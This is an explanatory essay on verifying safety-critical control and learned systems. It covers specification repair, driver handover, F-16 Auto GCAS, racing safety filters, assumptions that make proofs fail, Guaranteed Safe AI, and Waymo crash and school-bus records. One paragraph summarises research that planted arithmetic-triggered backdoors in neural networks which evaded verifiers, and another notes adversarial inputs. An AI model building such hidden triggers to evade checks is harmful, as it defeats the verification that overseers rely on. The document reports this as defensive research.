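The box repair needs a total slack of 0.33 and the acceleration repair needs 0.82, so the algorithm shrinks the box. This changes what counts as a collision instead of letting the car accelerate more gently. The algorithm also adds distances and accelerations as if they were the same quantity. The designer can prevent the box repair by choosing which parts the algorithm may change, or by weighting them differently.

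A second example is a race in which the automated car must exceed a speed of 0.5 after 0.2 seconds if its rival starts at 0.5 or faster. The automated car starts from rest with a maximum acceleration of 1, so it can reach only 0.2 by then. One repair lowers the target to 0.2. Another raises the threshold for the rival's speed to 0.56. The rival starts at 0.55, so the car meets this version only because the requirement no longer applies.

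### Will the driver respond in time?

The handover proof takes $T$ as given. Sadigh cites reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the driver and the task. Someone who has been reading probably needs longer, because they also have to work out what is happening on the road.

The car from earlier sections travels at 20 m/s and needs 33.3 m to stop. If the system assumes that the driver responds within $T = 2.5$ seconds, the car can cover another 50 m before braking, so the system has to warn the driver at least 83.3 m from an obstacle. If a driver warned at that distance takes 4 seconds and the car holds its speed until then, only 3.3 m remain when braking starts, and the car hits the obstacle at 68 km/h. If one driver in a hundred takes longer than $T$, the guarantee doesn't hold for 1% of handovers.

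An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, however long $T$ is. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in 2016. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" just before the jet fell through 11,000 feet, and then "pull up" at around 8,000 feet. The instructor also called over the radio three times.

That pilot's case fits a wider pattern. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a review that Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, began in 2003. Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

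### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student, prompts the pilot first. If the pilot does nothing, it performs a recovery manoeuvre, with a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

According to Shapiro, the technology was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme because of an accident study. Mapes later found that study unusable because it didn't relate crashes to flying hours. A later test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of normal service, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate per pull-up is below about 0.2%.

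The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

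Even a dozen saves is strong evidence that the system works, because each aircraft would probably have crashed without it. But the count doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent or the times it pulled up needlessly.

More air forces are adopting the idea. The US Navy will install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. After losing an F-16V at sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up work on Taiwan's version, which is now in testing, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract for a system that takes over its F-16s if the pilot loses consciousness.

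### A gentler filter for racing drivers

Auto GCAS does not need to intervene in most flights, but a racing driver spends much of every lap close to the limit, so how a filter intervenes matters more. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Both used the same safety value, which a neural network learned over three weeks of simulated driving without a model of the car.

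The last-moment filter switches to the fallback policy only when the safety value reaches zero. The human-centred filter works like a barrier function. It accepts an action if at least 70% of the current safety value will remain at the next step, and otherwise looks for an acceptable action close to the driver's. Suppose the value is 10 and full throttle would reduce it to 6 at the next step. The last-moment filter would allow full throttle, while the human-centred filter would reduce the throttle so that the value fell only to 7.

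"Early" is relative here, because with the filter acting 30 times a second, the rule still allows the safety value to fall by 97% in a third of a second.

The filter also tries only 2,000 blends of the driver's input and the fallback's, because a wider search gave unsatisfactory safety results when the learned value was wrong. Arrows on the screen show how much the filter has changed the steering, throttle and brakes.

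The study had 83 participants, and the typical one had driven before but never raced. They drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with the human-centred filter (29 people), the last-moment filter (29) or no filter (25), and finally for another five minutes alone. All participants knew they might get help in the middle session, so the team could account for any placebo effect.

The table shows how the human-centred filter compared with each alternative in the middle session.

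| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute (leaving the track or colliding) | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Drivers' sense of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Smoothness, measured and reported | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
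| Trust in the assistant | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

Failures were close to zero with the human-centred filter, but for collisions alone it showed no significant advantage over either alternative. Oh and colleagues didn't train it against opponents that try to cause a crash, because a filter prepared for them would never let the driver overtake. They also didn't verify the learned safety value, so the low failure rate in tests doesn't guarantee safety.

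The study's conclusion that the filter doesn't compromise drivers' sense of control or comfort is a little too strong. The drivers without a filter gave the highest average scores for both, and groups of 25 to 29 people are too small to rule out a modest loss.

### Late and forceful, or early and gentle?

Drivers using the last-moment filter felt less in control than they had without help, even though in theory it gives them the most freedom and it intervened less often than the human-centred filter (19.7% of the time, against 30.3%). Its corrections were larger, averaging 0.305 against 0.184 on controls that range from −1 to 1. The size of the corrections seems to matter more to people than how often they happen.

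A late, forceful correction still makes sense in a fighter, because pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and a filter that nudged them away from it would interfere with low-level missions. Staying close to the person's input is also useful only if that input reflects what they want, which it doesn't when a pilot is unconscious.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Drivers rated the last-moment filter as significantly less predictable than no filter, but their answers to the two questions used for that rating barely agreed with each other. Oh and colleagues suspect that abrupt corrections make people less willing to rely on a filter.

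Relying too much on the filter is also a problem. In the final session, when no one had a filter, the two groups that had used one drove slower laps than in the middle session, while the group that had never had one kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, and ten minutes is a short time to become dependent on a filter. If the effect is real, it also makes handovers less dependable, because drivers with less practice would be taking over in the most difficult situations.

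Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act. Auto GCAS already prompts the pilot in a similar way. The cue gives people a chance to correct their own mistake and perhaps learn from it. If they miss the cue, the filter still intervenes.

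## Why can a system with a valid proof still fail?

A safety proof shows that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. If the system fails anyway and the proof contains no mistake, at least one assumption was false:

$$(A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow \text{safe}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg\,\text{safe} \rightarrow (\neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n)$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from a stopped vehicle, is provably safe if it can brake at 6 m/s², because it stops in 33.3 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m and hits the vehicle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 40} = 8.9$ m/s, or 32 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption of 6 m/s² braking does not hold on the wet road.

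A false assumption doesn't always cause a crash, which makes it harder to notice. On a damp road that allows braking at 5.5 m/s², the car stops in 36.4 m and nobody learns that the assumption was wrong. A car could drive on damp roads like this for years before reaching one slippery enough to cause a crash.

| What the proof assumes | How the assumption can fail for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Disturbances stay within the bound | The road is wet |
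| The learned component is as accurate as it was in tests | Glare makes the network overestimate the gap |
| The requirement describes what people want | The formula permits a crash that nobody meant to permit |
| The deployed program matches the verified model | The car's computer rounds numbers differently |

Assumptions about people can fail too, such as the bound $\delta$ on the error in a model of a driver.

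### Disturbances outside the bound

The measurements behind a disturbance bound cover only the conditions in which they were taken. A thousand stops on a dry track might show that the brakes always slow the vehicle at between 6.0 and 7.1 m/s². Another thousand dry stops would make the team more confident in that range but would not show how the brakes perform in rain.

Simulators have the same weakness, because they include only the disturbances that somebody thought of. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm that must grasp a piece of space debris and pull it in without a collision. Its 20 requirements covered things such as where the gripper touches the object and how much force it applies. Experiments on a physical test bed exposed hardware limits that had not shown up in simulation, even where the requirements had seemed to hold.

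### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned component is not characterised as fully as a conventional one such as a brake. The brake's data sheet gives the range of pressures it accepts and a tolerance on the force it delivers. There is no equivalent for a neural network that estimates distances from images. The network produces an estimate for any array of pixels, including ones no camera has ever recorded, so there is no complete list of the inputs it should handle. Engineers know its error only on the images they have measured, and have no bound that holds for every image. Retraining it produces a different function, to which the old measurements and proofs may not apply.

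The surroundings are also hard to characterise. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour city traffic.

In the earlier example, the car could brake safely at an estimated gap of 35 m because the network's estimates were within 5% of the true gap in tests. If glare makes the network overestimate the gap by 20%, the car brakes when the true gap is only 29.2 m and hits the vehicle at 25 km/h, even with perfect brakes on a dry road.

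An attacker may also alter the inputs. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. A low average error rate offers little protection, because the attacker will look for the rare inputs on which the network fails.

### Requirements that people misread

Software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson has written that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". In temporal logic, one wrong letter is enough. Suppose an engineer wants the gap to stay at 5 m or more for ten seconds, but writes F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"):

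$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(g \ge 5)$$

A car that starts 40 m away satisfies this formula immediately and can then crash. Its robustness is +35, so a falsification tool would report no problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that tools have no safeguard against such mistakes, because they apply the property as written. Its studies of students and researchers who knew temporal logic found recurring misconceptions, including some about what "eventually" and "until" mean.

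*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can catch a bad specification. The researchers showed 62 participants a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a signal-temporal-logic specification of how one team could move. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan was possible. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Translating the formulas into English or decision trees made no significant difference.

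Many of the errors were dangerous. Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's answers by making them work through examples. This time, the 55 participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group just read the specifications. The other two had to draw example routes before answering, and for one of these groups, software checked that the routes obeyed the specification.

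| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. In the unchecked group, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

Many of the participants were novices, and engineers who know their own system may do better, but the game was also far simpler than driving on a road. One participant found a good way to do falsification by hand, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest automating this with software that generates behaviours that only just satisfy the specification and shows them to people.

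### Arithmetic that differs from the model

Most network verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Calculated from left to right, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ therefore gives 0, but reordering it as $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the network's output can vary between them.

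Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can overturn a verified result. They took 64 images for which a verifier had reported that no small change would alter the network's answer, and adjusted the brightness of each until the check only just succeeded. They then searched the supposedly safe range for an image that the network classified differently. They found such an image in 82 of 320 cases, across five ways of running the same calculations. On colour images, the search succeeded most often against a graphics-processor method that runs faster but makes larger rounding errors. It succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with that method, and for 6 with another method on the same kind of processor.

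In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted hidden behaviour in neural networks that appears only under particular arithmetic. One digit-recognition network was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 0.11% on a graphics processor that handled one image at a time, and 98.11% when the processor handled ten at once. They tried ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of planted behaviour. All ten detected the easiest kind, but none detected two of the others. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't solve this, because the deployed network would still round its calculations.

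How much rounding error matters depends on where the network came from. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) applied a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic to three ordinarily trained image classifiers, then searched for images that would refute its certificates. The search found none at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the search now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, depending on the network.

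Murray's repair calculates how much rounding can change the outputs, and certifies an image only if the network's margin is large enough to cover that change as well. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. The certificates are still valid only if the deployed computer follows the standard rounding rules.

A rounding error of a millionth of a degree in a controller's steering angle is just another small disturbance. A network that chooses between braking and accelerating is more vulnerable, because a tiny error can change its choice when the scores for the two actions are nearly equal. Even so, rain is probably a bigger risk than rounding errors for a team that trained its own network, though both are a concern if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

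### Repairs and their limits

The most direct remedy is to check the proof's assumptions while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues want engineers to identify, during design, assumptions that together guarantee the requirement and that the system can monitor efficiently. Ideally these would be the weakest assumptions that suffice, but stronger ones may be easier to monitor or to explain to a human operator. In the space-debris project, runtime monitors detected faults that the engineers had injected.

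A monitor has to raise the alarm while the system can still avoid failure. On the wet road, this means before the gap falls below 50 m. If the car detects how slippery the road is only when it brakes hard at 40 m, the warning comes too late. A rain sensor can give an earlier warning, but it measures water on the windscreen, not the tyres' grip on the road.

Another kind of monitor compares each image with the training data and switches to a fallback if the image is too unfamiliar. Suppose it catches 99% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, 99% of its alarms will be false. Engineers could make it wait for several flagged images in a row, but a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in each extra tenth of a second. The monitor also checks only whether an image is unfamiliar,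 so it will let through an ordinary image that the network misjudges.

Widening the bound avoids the need to detect anything. If engineers design for 4 m/s², the car always keeps 50 m, even in the dry. If they design for ice at 1 m/s², it needs 200 m, which is ten seconds of driving, and other drivers will fill the space. Seshia and colleagues describe a similar problem in verification, where an overly broad model of the environment produces so many spurious failures that the results are useless. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger range than necessary in the hope of covering rounding errors, which guarantees nothing without a calculated bound on those errors.

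Finally, engineers can repeat the verification after every update. This took 3.6 hours for the highway network that Prebet and colleagues checked, so it could run overnight. The proof attempt for the colour-camera braking system took 550 hours on a graphics processor, or about 23 days. A team that retrained such a network every week would need at least four processors to keep up. A new chip or software library can also require a new check, since it may change the arithmetic. A safety filter avoids part of this work because its proof doesn't depend on the policy, but a retrained perception network still needs checking.

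### How far can proof reach?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose a programme called Verified AI, which aims for AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. Verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a requirement, and learning makes all three harder to write down. For the requirement, they suggest specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, a rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write and doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels. The difficulty remains, though, because the car still has to detect each object.

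Their other principles are to gather data actively for the environment model, simplify learned components into forms that verifiers can handle, and develop randomised and quantitative methods alongside yes-or-no proofs. They also want verification to be part of design and to continue at runtime. They call these principles a starting point.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the goal of guaranteed safety to AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. The co-authors include Seshia and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in critical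 systems, and they cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Where people are too complex to model accurately, the verifier would have to cover a set of possible behaviours, much as a disturbance bound covers a set of possible disturbances.

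Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

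Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, and so intractable in the worst case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet current tools routinely solve useful cases.

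Defenders reply that the relevant science is better than the critics suggest. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the Standard Model and general relativity cover all the physics of everyday life. Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, adds that every engineering discipline has precise models whose parameters come from physics and experiments. A mechanical engineer, for example, can look up the fatigue load of a ball bearing in a handbook.

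This is convincing for ball bearings, which factories make to a specification, but not for weather. The car on the wet road fails because it lacks information about how slippery the next 40 m are, not because physicists misunderstand friction. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

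Their main answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and there are ten steps a second, this gives 96.5% for an hour's drive. But someone has to establish $\epsilon$, and an estimate made on dry roads will be far too low in the rain.

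They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner only needs to find one course of action that works, and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. Their last reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can check them.

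Newcomb and Ochoa's February 2026 review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, covered 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found persistent problems with large models and little validation in the real world.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed the direction of the research programme that Dalrymple led on this idea. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper" AI that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since moved away from its machine-learning strand and shifted its applications from physical systems towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* gives the new aim as helping verification keep pace with software written by AI. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI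 can help prove production software and hardware correct. The critics' objection is weaker for software because, unlike a road's grip, a program's behaviour depends on code that a verifier can read.

AI is also reducing the work needed to produce proofs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop a machine-checked proof of the rounding theory, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements to check that they meant what was intended. An engineer who delegates the proof of a car's safety to AI would still have to do this audit, and Siu and colleagues' participants got a similar task wrong more than half the time.

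## What does the record of driverless cars on public roads show?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for this comparison. But its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal but doesn't show up in crash statistics unless the car hits something.

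### How a company decides that a car is ready

Waymo describes a safety case as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. It covers the system, the methods and metrics for testing it, and the test results. It aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk", so someone has to judge how much risk is reasonable.

For the braking car, the stopping-distance proof would be only one part of the safety case. The proof's assumptions about the brakes and sensors would be separate claims, supported by track tests and labelled images.

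Waymo's cars may not use the filters and proofs that academics publish. Waymo's account of its software in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions a method for predicting what other road users intend, features that stop the car from blocking buses, and sensors for avoiding collisions. It doesn't specify whether the prediction method is a neural network, whether a separate module checks each planned path, or whether anyone has proved anything about either. Waymo does claim level 4 automation, which by definition includes some kind of fallback, because the system must manage its own failures and stop safely without a driver.

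Three standards are relevant to learned components. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should include. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera and network misjudge a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. None of them requires a mathematical proof that a neural network is safe.

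In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can examine the certification afterwards. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some of the standards don't apply to such a car.

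### Fewer crashes per mile

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has independently compared the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers. The data weren't directly comparable, because the federal reports on driverless cars included even trivial contact, while people fail to report over half of their crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand.

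About 22% of 736 incidents met this test or might have. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes known to have injured someone, it was 81% lower (68% to 89%). It is not known whether another seven Waymo crashes injured anyone. Even if all seven did, and none of the human drivers' crashes with unknown injuries did, Waymo's injury rate would be 72% lower.

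The results for particular types of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but this is based on two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists. That rate is 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

Waymo's own figures go up to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The crash counts and intervals in this table are calculated from the reductions Waymo published, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly.

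| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The reduction was much larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (96%) than for rear-end injury crashes (48%). The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes would make sense if other drivers are running into the Waymo. In the IIHS data on two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was in front 13 times and behind twice.

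### Is the average human a fair benchmark?

The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that this standard is "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe", though they defend it as a measure of how people actually drive. Waymo has also compared its car with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Waymo can't turn that comparison into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

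Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This explains some of the difference in injuries, but not why there were so many fewer crashes of any kind.

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The count of serious injuries may be too low, because it depends on police reports and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If the true count were 10 instead of 3, the reduction in serious injuries would still be 83%.

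Waymo's employees wrote the papers behind its method, though these were peer reviewed and the data are public. The IIHS team made its own subjective judgements about the crashes but had to rely on the mileage that Waymo reported. None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result. The bigger limitation is that the result applies only to Waymo, on the streets where it already operates, so it can't show that a Cybercab is safe or that a Waymo would be safe in snow.

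### The school buses

US drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In August 2025 Waymo began releasing software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off.

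Waymo's recall report lists 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions, and states that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding crashes kept working throughout. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

A filter that only prevents collisions would not have fixed this. At 5 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 40 cm, so a last-moment filter lets it drive past the bus unless somebody is almost touching the bumper. The system needs a separate requirement. An obvious first attempt is

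$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{stopped for bus} \land \text{signals on}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{stopped}\big)$$

In words, the rule is that a car that has stopped for a school bus is still stopped at the next moment if the bus's signals are on. In the first known incident, on 22 September 2025, the car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on. If it never came to a complete stop, it didn't break this rule. A better version is $\mathbf{G}(\text{signals on} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{passing bus})$.

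Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. But the violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January, the latest two days earlier.

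At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US transport accident investigator's preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with people may well be right, but that comparison is irrelevant if the requirement is to stop every time.

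On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That period included the summer holiday.

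The query does not show that the fix failed. The August software had been widely used for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period since then is much longer. The regulator keeps the real number of incidents confidential, but suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 in those two months and 30 in the next seven months of school. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 4, which would still mean that the cars broke the law about once a week.

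### Harm after the first impact

In 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, then dragged them, which Teoh and colleagues say probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October.

The car may have been unable to avoid the first impact, but it could have avoided the dragging. A guarantee that the car never enters the failure set does not help once the car is in it. Engineers need a second requirement for what the car does after a collision, such as staying still until somebody has checked for people underneath. The usual fallback of pulling over to the kerb is sensible after most minor crashes but could kill a person trapped under the wheels.

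### What can crash counts show that a proof can't?

Crash counts reflect whatever happened on the road, including anything a model would have left out. No proof about a braking car could have shown that Waymo's cars would be in 82% fewer injury crashes, because the number of crashes also depends on how often other people make mistakes.

But comparing crash rates takes a lot of driving, especially for the worst outcomes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 in 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of none. So the absence of fatal Waymo crashes in the study is very weak evidence about how often its cars have them. Waymo would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash for us to be 95% confident that its rate was below the human average.

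That is half of all the driving Waymo had done by June 2026, and the software kept changing throughout. The faulty August release was on the road for less than three months. A good record with earlier versions is some reassurance about the company's methods, but a change to the prediction method still triggered a feature that had caused no such trouble before.

A proof can cover a new release before any car uses it, even for situations that might come up once in a billion miles. In principle, engineers could have checked the August software against the rule about passing buses and found the conflict on a computer, but they would have had to think of the rule first. The proof would also have assumed that the car knows whether the bus's signals are on, and on 12 January the car received wrong information about them.
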